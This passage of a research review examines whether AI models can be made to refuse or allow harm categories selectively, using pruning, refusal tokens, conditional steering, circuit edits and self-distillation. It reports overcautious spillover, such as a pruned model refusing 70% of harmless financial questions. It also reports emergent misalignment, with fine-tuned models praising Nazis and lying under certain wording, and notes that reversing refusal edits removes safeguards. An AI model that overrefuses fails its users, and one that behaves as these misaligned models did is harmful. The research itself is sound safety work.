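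pruned weights = (top fraction q for harmful answers) − (top fraction p for harmless answers)

In Qwen 14B, q was 0.001% of the weights and p was 0.01%, so the protected list was ten times as long as the candidate list. The researchers tried many values of p and q, looking for the pair that kept the most accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, while bringing harmful answers close to zero on a separate set of 100 AdvBench requests.

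The final set contained about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Orgad (2026) said in a talk that the method usually takes a hundred or fewer weights from each matrix of about 4,000 rows by 4,000 columns.

### What the pruned models lost

The researchers tested the pruned models on five categories of harmful requests from a different dataset, HEx-PHI: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving low scores to refusals and vague answers, and high scores only to answers with specific content that would help with the request. Because an ordinary chat model would refuse most of these requests, the researchers tested the models under eight conditions meant to get past refusals. In the most demanding tests, they also disabled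 the weights responsible for refusing.

With refusal disabled, pruning could cut the harm score by 97% in Llama and Qwen 14B and by 92% in Qwen 32B, while lowering TriviaQA accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points. These harm scores come from AdvBench, which also supplied the examples used to choose the weights. Pruning was less effective on a further test with 150 requests. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B), so Llama and Qwen 32B kept a good deal of their ability to give harmful answers.

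Llama also had a weakness under one of the eight conditions. Its score after pruning rose from almost zero to 0.28 as the researchers increased the pressure, while both pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05.

The pruned models usually refused harmful requests when they still could, and often produced repetitive or meaningless text when they could not. According to Orgad, they remained coherent on other subjects.

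Three controls help rule out simpler explanations. Removing a random set of weights, of equal number and similar size, had almost no effect on harmful answers or on anything else. Removing the next-highest-ranked weights reduced harmful answers, but less than removing the top-ranked ones did, especially in the Qwen models. The researchers also applied the method to factual knowledge, using answers to trivia questions in place of harmful answers. Factual accuracy and harmful answering then declined at about the same rate. So the method does not find a separable set of weights for every ability, though Orgad and colleagues allow that some other abilities may be separable.

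The pruned models kept most of their general ability. Across 17 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following, scores fell most on instruction following, and the models became more inclined to refuse. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen 14B.

### Transfer between harm categories

In the experiment that matters most for tiers, Orgad and colleagues used one harm category to choose which weights to remove, then tested the pruned model on another. Many requests belong to two categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data, which is also a privacy violation. They therefore had a language model label each AdvBench request with every category it fitted, and checked the results by hand. To test whether removing malware weights affects privacy violations, they chose the weights using malware requests that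 did not involve privacy, then tested the model on privacy requests that did not involve malware. They ran a comparison only when at least 50 examples remained for choosing the weights, so some pairs of categories are missing.

Pruning weights chosen using harmful answers from a single category substantially reduced harmful answers in almost every other category tested. In Llama, for instance, pruning the weights chosen using malware answers also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

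The effect was strongest in Qwen 14B, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its harm categories share the most weights. Orgad explained that the pruned 14B model answered harmful requests only with gibberish, while the 32B model stayed more coherent and so received slightly higher harm scores. So the size of the transfer depends partly on how badly a model breaks down.

The researchers also compared the sets of weights directly, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If two sets of 100 weights share 50, the index is 50/150, or 0.33. In all three models, the sets for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, as did those for other pairs of harm categories. Chance cannot explain the overlap, because two random sets this small would share almost no weights.

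The sets for harmful answers had almost no overlap with the set for trivia questions. This is less informative than it seems, because the method had already removed the weights that matter most for harmless instructions, and trivia answers probably need many of the same ones. The overlap between harm categories may also reflect a shared style or format as well as shared harmfulness, because all the harmful answers came from the same dataset and the same altered copy of each model.

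An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The revised version drops the word "unified" and concludes that harmful answers rely "in part" on shared components. This describes the data better, because the sets of weights overlap but are not identical, and each category may also have weights of its own.

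The method could be adapted to look for those weights. Orgad and colleagues protected only harmless abilities, but a researcher could instead protect the weights for malware answers while pruning those for hate speech. If hate speech disappeared and malware answers survived, that would be direct evidence that pruning can remove one category of harmful answers and leave another intact.

### The effect of alignment training

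The weights behind harmful answers do not seem to be separate from the start. Orgad and colleagues compared base models, which have had only the first long round of training, with aligned versions trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They pruned each model by increasing amounts and measured how much its harmfulness and TriviaQA accuracy fell. If harmful answers have their own weights, harmfulness should fall steeply before accuracy does.

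Pruning that lowered accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points reduced harmful answers by 92% in the aligned Llama model but by only 48% in its base version. The Qwen base models were an exception, with reductions of about 93%. But they already refused or warned in 40% to 48% of cases before pruning, and the researchers suspect their original training data included examples of refusal.

For the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, the table shows the largest reduction in harmful answers that pruning achieved while lowering accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

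| Latest stage of training | With refusal left in place | With refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First round of training | 47% | Not tested |
| Mid-training | 55% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 78% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After Olmo was fine-tuned on example answers, pruning worked mainly by making it refuse more often, and disabling refusal removed more than half of the effect. After the next stage, which trained Olmo to favour the better of two answers, pruning reduced harmful answers even with refusal disabled. Mistral 7B Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions without explicit safety training, resembled the earlier Olmo checkpoint. Pruning reduced its harmful answers by 90%, but by 40% when the researchers disabled refusal.

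Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment training first teaches a model to refuse and later concentrates the weights behind harmful answers into a small, separable set. This is plausible, but the later checkpoints had also received more training of every kind, and the researchers acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could identify the cause.

The timing differs from what Maruyama and Pace found in the activations of the same Olmo model, where the harm categories had mostly settled into their relative positions early in the first round of training. A model may therefore be able to distinguish kinds of harm long before the weights it uses to write harmful answers become separable from its other weights.

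The results also seem to depend on model size. Pruning could not separate harmful from harmless abilities in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. It could in the 7B model, but accuracy fell considerably, and it worked best in the 14B and 32B models. Orgad and colleagues suggest that harmful abilities also overlap more in larger models, so a targeted change becomes more likely to affect all of them. The size experiment doesn't test that, because it measured separation from harmless abilities, not overlap between harm categories.

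### Producing harm and recognising it

A verified-user tier needs a model that understands harm even while helping with risky work, so it matters whether the pruned weights also support that understanding. Orgad and colleagues gave the models harmful requests and asked them to answer the request, judge whether it was harmful, or explain why it was. The table shows results before and after pruning. For the first four rows, the researchers bypassed refusals to measure the models' underlying ability, but for the last row they let the models refuse.

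| Measure | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests recognised as harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Refusals when asked to explain the harm | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |

After pruning, the models almost entirely stopped producing harmful answers but could still recognise and explain harm fairly well, so producing harm must depend partly on different weights from recognising and explaining it. But the separation is incomplete. Llama called 32% of harmless requests harmful after pruning, up from 2%, and both models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful. Someone using the pruned Qwen model to study an attack would get very little help, even though the model kept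 most of the relevant knowledge.

The researchers also pruned the weights behind refusal. Harmful answers increased, as expected, but explanations got worse. Qwen's score for explanations fell from 5.0 to 3.7 with one way of choosing the weights and to 2.4 with another. Some of its reasons were fluent but absurd. It objected to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" was ambiguous, and to one about building a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) because of the cost. A provider that made a cyber model more permissive by pruning its refusal weights could therefore damage the judgement its users need.

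The weights for refusing and for producing harmful answers also differ in where they are in the model. Pruning refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers had the same effect as pruning them in every layer. For the weights that produce harmful answers, the researchers had to prune in half of Llama's layers to match the full effect, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough. The sets of weights for producing, refusing, recognising and explaining harm overlapped very little, with a Jaccard index below 0.033 for every pair.

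Pruning did not erase information about harmful subjects from the models. After further training on 30 harmful examples, they recovered part of their ability to give harmful answers. Some of the new answers had the right form but no useful detail. One, for example, described a tool but stopped before explaining how it worked.

### From removing an ability to granting permission

These results support the claim that the model uses shared weights to produce different kinds of harmful answers, but they are weak evidence about whether tiered access can work. Orgad and colleagues removed an ability, whereas a tier changes when the model refuses to use an ability it already has. The pruning experiments do not test whether that change can be limited to a single category.

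The separation between producing and refusing harmful answers weakens the inference further. If the two use largely different weights, we can infer little from shared production weights about whether refusal can be selective. The pruned weights are also necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, so using them in one category need not trigger harmful answers in another.

The experiments also cover only some of the kinds of help that tiers have to separate. None of the five test categories is biology, so the experiments give no evidence on whether a model uses the same weights to write exploits and to answer dangerous questions about pathogens. They don't test selectivity within cybersecurity either. Orgad described the malware prompts as requests such as writing code that hacks into something, which most models should refuse. The coding benchmarks contain ordinary programming problems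 that no model has reason to refuse. Neither tests whether a pruned model could still write an exploit to test a patch, which is the kind of help a cyber tier exists to provide.

### Spillover onto financial advice

Orgad and colleagues tested one kind of legitimate request that resembles harmful ones. Developers train models to refuse some financial questions, such as how to profit from insider trading, but most are harmless. The researchers generated harmless financial questions, modelled on examples from HEx-PHI, and compared the answers before and after pruning.

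| Response to harmless financial questions | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 2.3% → 70.1% | 0% → 1.4% | 0% → 0.5% |
| Apologised | 0% → 0% | 0% → 73.0% | 0% → 45.9% |
| Gave a long answer | 86.4% → 12.1% | 98.7% → 93.3% | 98.8% → 89.7% |

Llama refused 70% of the questions about financial advice, while the Qwen models tended to apologise and then answer anyway. The answers were also slightly less coherent. Orgad and colleagues attribute this spillover to how close financial advice is to subjects the models have learned to refuse. General benchmarks would not have revealed it, since Llama kept most of its factual knowledge and reasoning ability.

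The spillover increased refusals, which suggests that suppressing harmful answers can also suppress legitimate help with related requests. That would affect any provider that prunes its public model. The result does not show that allowing one kind of risky help would reduce refusals elsewhere. Security work may be affected more than finance, because a request to find vulnerabilities is often much closer to something a model should refuse than an ordinary question about savings is. Given the difference between Llama and the Qwen models, a provider could not assume the damage would be small without testing its own model on its users' actual requests.

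## Experiments that train a model to refuse one category

A provider could train a model to refuse one harm category instead of pruning it. A verified-user tier needs roughly the opposite change, allowing one category, but either change should affect only its target category. A model trained to refuse fraud should refuse fraud requests worded differently from those in its training data. It should still answer harmless questions about bank transfers, and its answers on medicine or politics should not change. A high refusal rate on harmful prompts doesn't show that the last two conditions are met, because a model that refused everything would score 100%.

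### Refusal tokens

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on answers that each began with a special token. One token marked ordinary answers, and five marked different kinds of refusal. The trained model predicts one of these tokens before it writes anything else. The provider can set a threshold between 0 and 1 for each category of refusal. If a category's token is the most probable refusal token and its probability exceeds the threshold, the software inserts it and the model usually then refuses. Without retraining the model, the provider can lower the threshold to get more refusals in that category or block the token to get fewer.

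Blocking one category's token reduced refusals in that category and had little effect on the others. The exception was the category of requests that treat the model as a person, such as by asking for its opinion. Many of these also fit another category, so the model could still refuse under another token when one was blocked. For example, a request for stock tips might call for a refusal because the model has no current prices, or because it should not give financial advice.

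Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two categories raised the refusal rate from 85.2% to 90.1% in one and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other. The model's refusal rate barely changed, from 11.6% to 11.9%, on questions that it should answer but that resemble ones it should refuse. A model with a single token for all refusals refused 22.8% of these questions at the same threshold.

But only one of the five categories concerns safety. The rest cover problems such as incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot do. The experiment therefore shows that a model can distinguish between different reasons for refusing, which fits the finding by Joad and colleagues that refusals of harmful requests can collapse while some other refusals survive. It does not show that a model can distinguish malware from hate speech.

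Jain and colleagues also tested whether training a model to refuse one kind of question makes it refuse others. They trained a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. Its refusal rate rose from about 0% to 15% on ordinary trivia questions and from about 40% to 50% in other categories. As few as 200 refusal examples had an effect. But neither rate rose when the researchers added one answerable question about dated events for every refusal example.

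### Steering that depends on the subject

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, switched refusal on by category without changing any weights. Ordinary steering adds a refusal vector v to the activations h whatever the prompt. The conditional version first checks the prompt against a second vector, c, which represents a category:

h′ = h + f(s) α v, where f(s) = 1 if s > θ and 0 otherwise

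α sets the strength of the steering, s measures how closely the activations line up with c, and θ is a threshold. In some layers the test is whether s is below θ, rather than above it. The vector c only identifies the subject, much as r₁ did in the worked example with two categories, and v causes the refusal.

To build the category vectors, the researchers took 1,300 everyday instructions and rewrote each as five prompts, one each about crime planning, hate speech, health advice, legal opinions and sexual content. They set aside 500 prompts per category for testing. With these vectors they could add refusals in a chosen category, remove them by subtracting v, or combine conditions, such as refusing any request about hate speech or legal opinions. Rules that added refusals in some categories while removing them in others worked less well, which the researchers suggest happened because the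 conditions conflicted.

The researchers could also reverse a condition, so that the model refused everything outside one category. The model then refused even subjects that had not been used to build the vectors, including malware and gambling. The restriction worked better when the permitted category was hate speech than when it was legal opinions. In general, it worked better the further the permitted category's prompts were in meaning from all the others. That is discouraging for dual-use help, where the requests to allow and the requests to refuse are often very close in meaning.

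In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested conditional steering on close neighbours of harmful requests. For each model, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered in useful detail. They had another language model write 19 variants of each prompt, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, along with ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours kept the form of the original request, and five reused its alarming words.

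| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1% → 82.5% | 98.6% → 82.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 67.5% | 99.2% → 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% |

Conditional steering worked on many new wordings, but it made Llama refuse more than a quarter of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.07 points, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the damage. The harmless requests that the steering blocked mostly shared the form of a harmful request in Llama, and its words in Gemma.

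With a newer method, AlphaSteer, all four models refused more harmful prompts and answered more of the harmless neighbours, so some of the loss in harmless answers is specific to the earlier method. But Llama still answered only 73.8% of the harmless neighbours, and AlphaSteer lowered the four models' MMLU scores by 2.5 to 10.3 points.

About a third of the full PatchBench collection concerns cybersecurity, and for Llama the share is 58%. Canesse and colleagues do not break down their main results by subject, so it is unclear whether Llama's poor results are related to cyber requests.

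### Editing the circuit behind a category's refusals

Conditional steering requires special software that inspects and changes activations while the model runs. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to put the same selectivity into the weights. Their method, C-Δθ, first looks for a circuit, the small part of the model that matters most for refusing requests in a category, and then edits only the weights in that circuit.

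To find the circuit, the researchers run the model twice on each harmful prompt. In one run the prompt is followed by the opening of a refusal, such as "I have to decline", and in the other by the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure! Allow me to". They then consider the individual output channels of the model's feed-forward blocks, which are the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. For each channel, they estimate how the refusing run would change if that channel carried its value from the complying run. The measure of change is

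KL(p_refusing ‖ p_swapped)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Swapping more than 100,000 channels one at a time would be slow, so the researchers estimate the effects from gradients at a few points between the two runs. They average the size of each channel's effect over all the prompts and keep the top 15% or 20% of channels, whose weights make up less than 5% of the model.

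For the edit, they train two copies of the model on the category's harmful prompts. One copy learns to begin with a refusal and the other learns to begin by complying. In both, only weights in the circuit may change. The edited model is then

θ_new = θ + α(θ_refuse − θ_comply)

where θ stands for the original weights. Subtracting the compliant copy cancels whatever both copies learned, such as the style of the prompts, and leaves mostly the difference between refusing and complying. The researchers choose α to give the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones under a limit, set at 10% for most categories and 15% for health and legal opinions.

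They tested six models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion weights, on the five categories Lee and colleagues had used. Each test used 500 prompts from one category and 500 harmless ones.

| Category | Harmful refused, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful refused, Gemma 3 4B | Harmful refused after editing, all six models | Harmless refused after editing, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
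| Crime | 42.2% → 83.6% | 34.8% → 90.8% | 67.0–90.8% | 2.6–10.8% |
| Hate | 61.8% → 83.6% | 64.6% → 91.0% | 71.8–92.8% | 1.0–5.4% |
| Health | 12.2% → 51.4% | 4.6% → 52.2% | 14.2–66.4% | 0.6–10.8% |
| Legal | 4.4% → 42.6% | 1.0% → 36.8% | 26.0–65.0% | 6.2–15.8% |
| Sexual | 8.4% → 63.8% | 8.0% → 74.2% | 50.4–84.0% | 1.2–12.8% |

Before editing, the models refused at most 1.4% of the harmless prompts. The edit worked best for crime and hate, which the models already refused fairly often, and worst for health and legal opinions, where the line between acceptable and unacceptable is less clear. Some of the prompts labeled harmful are mild. One crime prompt asks for three words for plotting a heist, and a similar health prompt asks for three words on feeling unwell. In the health and legal categories, the model is largely learning to avoid a topic.

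Kasliwal and colleagues tuned the competing methods to refuse harmful prompts at a comparable rate, then compared how many harmless prompts each refused. Ordinary steering refused 22% to 68% of them. Conditional steering was erratic. On crime, it made Llama 3.2 1B refuse 48.6% of harmless prompts, while on sexual content, Llama 3.2 3B refused only 9.8% of harmful ones. Plain fine-tuning on about 700 refusals did worst, producing models that refused almost every harmful prompt but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. Like the experiment with dated questions, this shows that training on refusals alone can easily produce a model that refuses nearly everything.

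The evidence that the circuit itself matters is mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, C-ΔΘ worked much better for crime than an edit to the same type of weights without the circuit restriction. The model refused 83.6% of harmful prompts and 2.6% of harmless ones after C-ΔΘ, compared with 86.0% and 15.4% after the unrestricted edit. But for sexual content, the unrestricted edit made the model refuse as many harmful prompts as C-ΔΘ did, and only about half as many harmless ones.

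As another control, the researchers edited the lowest-scoring channels. In Llama 3.1 8B, this produced about 20 percentage points fewer refusals of harmful prompts than editing the selected channels, averaged over the five categories, so the choice of channels mattered. In Gemma 3 4B, the average gap was under 4 points. Much of the effect in Gemma may therefore come from the difference between the two trained copies, wherever in the feed-forward blocks the researchers apply it.

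### Spillover into other categories

The trained refusals also applied to new wordings in outside benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B refused 84.5% of 200 HarmBench requests before editing and at least 96.5% after each of the five edits. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts often disguise a harmful request, its refusal rate rose from 32.0% to between 53.4% and 92.4%, with the largest increase after the edit for sexual content. MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original in the two models the researchers examined most closely, but the edit for sexual content lowered Llama's score for following instructions by 8.5 points.

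An edit that targets sexual content but makes a model refuse disguised requests of every kind evidently affects more than sexual content. The table shows this more directly, giving Gemma 3 4B's refusals on five groups of prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful prompts in 44 categories.

| Test prompts | No edit | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
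| Crime | 63.9% | 92.8% | 85.0% | 93.9% | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| Hate | 78.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Health | 10.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Legal | 40.0% | 100.0% | 70.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Sexual | 55.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

In four of the five rows, an edit for another category raised refusals more than the matching edit did, whereas selective edits would each have had their largest effect on their own group. Some of the groups are small (health has only ten prompts), so the exact order means little, but every edit raised refusals in every group. The same happened in Llama 3.1 8B, where the crime edit raised refusals on the health prompts from 50% to 90%.

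The circuits for different categories overlap heavily. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Jaccard index for any two categories was between 0.54 and 0.61, whereas two random sets, each containing a fifth of the channels, would have an index of about 0.11. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that the categories share much of one refusal mechanism. Their procedure may favour that result, because it compares refusing with complying on the same prompt and so picks out channels that matter for refusal in general as readily as channels particular to crime. The training also does not reward the model for continuing to answer the other categories.

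The researchers present this transfer as a benefit, and a provider that only wants a safer model might agree. But it suggests a problem for tiered access. The researchers note that someone with the weights could subtract the same difference to suppress refusals, and that the overlap would let them target one small set of weights to affect several categories at once. A provider that reversed this edit to relax refusals for security work would probably relax them for other harms too. The researchers did not test this, and fine-tuning a model to comply in one category could turn out differently.

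They did combine edits for several categories in one model. Where two circuits share a channel, the combined edit averages the two changes. Where only one circuit includes the channel, the combined edit applies half of that circuit's change.

| Model and combined categories | Refusals with each category's edit alone | Refusals with the combined edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B: crime, hate | 81.2%, 88.2% | 80.6%, 82.0% |
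| Llama 3.2 3B: crime, hate, sexual | 81.2%, 88.2%, 51.8% | 80.0%, 82.2%, 43.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: crime, hate, health | 81.2%, 88.2%, 35.8% | 79.8%, 80.2%, 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: sexual, health | 51.8%, 35.8% | 32.6%, 28.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B: sexual, health | 88.2%, 53.0% | 82.2%, 39.6% |

Refusals of harmless prompts stayed at or below 3%. The paper describes the losses on Llama as about two percentage points, which is true for crime, but the loss was six to eight points for hate and as much as 19 for sexual content. Halving the changes that belong to only one circuit probably explains part of this. The crime edit alone on Llama 3.2 3B scored 67.0% in the main results and 81.2% here, so the outcome depends a good deal on the settings. All the figures come from a single training run per model and category. The combined models were tested only on harmless prompts and the categories they were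 meant to refuse, so the experiment does not show whether they would still answer requests in a category left out of the combination.

### Paired prompts on one topic

The harmless prompts in the C-ΔΘ tests were everyday instructions, far from the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained and tested Qwen3 8B on requests close to that line. They wanted it to refuse political propaganda and targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same political topics.

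Their method, boundary-aware self-distillation, trains the model on its own answers. For a harmful prompt, the researchers add an instruction to refuse, collect the model's answer and use a separate classifier to check that it is a refusal. They then train the model to give that refusal without the instruction. A single attempt failed to produce a usable refusal for about 20% of prompts. Discarding these could have removed the hardest cases, so they retried with stronger instructions until only 0.2% of prompts still had no usable refusal. For harmless prompts, the training penalises the model for moving away from the original model's word probabilities.

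The model learns the boundary from pairs of prompts that share a topic. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in Australia's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency enforced that policy maliciously. Since both prompts name the same agency and policy, the model has to tell them apart by what the user wants done rather than by subject. Some pairs were deliberately borderline.

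When the researchers trained the model on harmful political prompts alone, its refusals of such prompts rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. The effect extended well outside politics, with the share of unsafe answers across three general benchmarks of harmful requests falling from 26.3% to 0.1%. This apparent gain in safety came from the model refusing almost anything that looked risky. It also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 2%.

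Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts from the pairs to the training data reduced refusals of harmless prompts near the boundary. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of the harmless halves fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful halves fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The table shows the results for each type of harmless training data after longer training, averaged over two runs.

| Training data | Harmful halves refused | Harmless halves refused | Unsafe answers on general benchmarks | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
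|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Not reported | Not reported | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Political refusals only | 95.6% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Refusals and general harmless prompts | 89.8% | 31.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| Refusals, general harmless prompts and boundary prompts | 87.4% | 1.8% | 19.0% | 9.0% |

General harmless data restored most of the model's willingness to answer XSTest and removed most of the spillover onto other harms. Unsafe answers on the general benchmarks rose back to around 20%, not far below the original 26%. In both rows with harmless data, the model still refused about 75% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.5% before training.

 

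The rows differ in some other details, including where the harmless answers came from. In a more closely matched comparison that isolates the effect of the boundary prompts, adding them cut refusals of the harmless halves from 53.0% to 4.6%, while unsafe answers on the general benchmarks and refusals on XSTest hardly changed. In a second model, a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's R1, the same addition also cut refusals of the harmless halves, from 82.0% to 28.7%, which is still far too many.

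The political refusals also carried over to new prompts, including a set that an earlier version of the researchers' software generated. Coverage again depended on the training data. A model trained on prompts of varied length refused more of the harmful prompts than one trained only on the harmful prompt from each pair, especially among prompts of eight words or fewer. The same classifier, WildGuard, checked the training answers and scored the refusals, so any errors it makes could affect both.

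### Which kinds of selectivity the results support

The evidence that a model can be trained to refuse one harm category without affecting others is weak and depends on the method. C-ΔΘ raised refusals in every category the researchers checked. López-Ávila and colleagues changed the training data and came closer to confining refusals to one subject, which suggests that shared machinery does not make spillover inevitable. But their general benchmarks pool many kinds of harm, so the average could hide a large change in one category.

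There is better evidence that a model can learn to refuse some requests within a category while answering others, but it comes only from politics, where the prompt itself shows whether the user wants an explanation or propaganda. More paired prompts cannot teach a model to recognize a fact that the prompt leaves out, such as whether a server's owner has consented to a penetration test.

None of these experiments trained a model to refuse cybersecurity or biology requests as a separate category. In the conditional steering experiments, malware was only one of the subjects the model was meant to refuse when it was restricted to a different subject. The C-ΔΘ tests only added bioweapons to the crime prompts in SORRY-Bench, with no separate score. Token Inoculation, the method in *Mark, Don't Erase*, trains a model on hazardous biology but makes the answers depend on a credential.

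## Experiments that train a model to comply in one category

To give verified users a more permissive model, a provider may have to fine-tune it on examples of compliance, as OpenAI did for security tasks with GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. The fine-tuned model might also start answering harmful requests in other categories, or it might start giving harmful answers to people who asked for nothing harmful. Most of the research concerns the second problem, and nearly all of it uses training examples in which the assistant harms an unsuspecting user. A model for verified users would instead be trained on examples of risky help that the user asked for and is allowed to have.

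### Emergent misalignment from insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported the second problem in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example, the user wanted ordinary code, and the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

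The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The researchers had picked those eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little. Only two of the 12 were more misaligned than their secure-code copies in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with at least 235 billion weights gave less aligned answers after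 training on insecure code. Experiments on small models may therefore understate the risk for the larger models that companies sell.

The misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, but its answers to unrelated questions were still no worse than those of the copy trained on secure code. A provider with a reliable test for the misalignment could stop training at that point.

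### How a stated purpose changes what the model learns

Betley and colleagues also ran a control that is much closer to tiered access. They kept the insecure code the same but changed the requests so that users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a course on secure coding. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests.

Since the assistant's answers were identical, writing insecure code cannot be enough to cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the result depends on what the examples imply about the assistant. An assistant seems malicious if it slips flaws into a stranger's program, but helpful if it gives a teacher the flawed code they asked for. If that is right, a provider could train a model on exploits without making it generally malicious, as long as the training requests make the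 legitimate purpose clear.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, used gradients to compare the directions in which training on examples from both datasets would push one set of weights in Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. Gradients often pointed in similar directions within a dataset, but were often perpendicular or opposed between datasets. The stated purpose evidently changes what the model would learn from the same code. It is less clear how strongly the two sets of gradients oppose each other, because Giordani subtracted an average before comparing them, and that alone can make two groups look opposed.

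Training on the control data can also lead to misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the legitimate-purpose data seven times and asked the eight questions again. Almost none of the answers to the plain questions were misaligned, but 7.1% were misaligned when the researchers added a line about preparing class materials and a note that the request was for legitimate purposes only. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same additions, so the additions alone did not cause the misalignment. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

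This is awkward for a verified-user tier because its users would naturally mention their authorisation and legitimate purpose, much as the requests in the training data would. Any misalignment of this kind would then appear mainly in conversations with those users, and a standard test with plain questions could miss it.

Adding harmless examples can also hide the problem. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the plain questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when the model was instructed to format its answer as Python code. In the experiments on political refusals, harmless training data greatly limited spillover, but those experiments did not include tests for a change that only certain wording would reveal.

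### Separate weights for misalignment and for harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues asked whether emergent misalignment from different kinds of training depends on the same weights. They used three training sets, one each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. They fine-tuned a model on one set, then applied the pruning method they had used for harmful answers to the model's answers to find the weights behind the misbehaviour. They removed those weights from the original model and fine-tuned it again. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it fell outside the subject of the training data.

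Pruning substantially reduced misalignment for all three kinds of training. Pruning the weights found with one training set often reduced the misalignment caused by another, so the misalignment from bad medical advice and from bad financial advice seems to depend partly on the same weights. The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on. A model can therefore learn a narrow behaviour without the broad misbehaviour, which fits the finding that the misbehaviour comes late in training.

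Removing random weights did not reduce emergent misalignment, nor did removing the weights behind harmful answers. But all three training sets contain bad advice to people who wanted good advice, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of training a model to give help that users requested.

### Inoculation prompting

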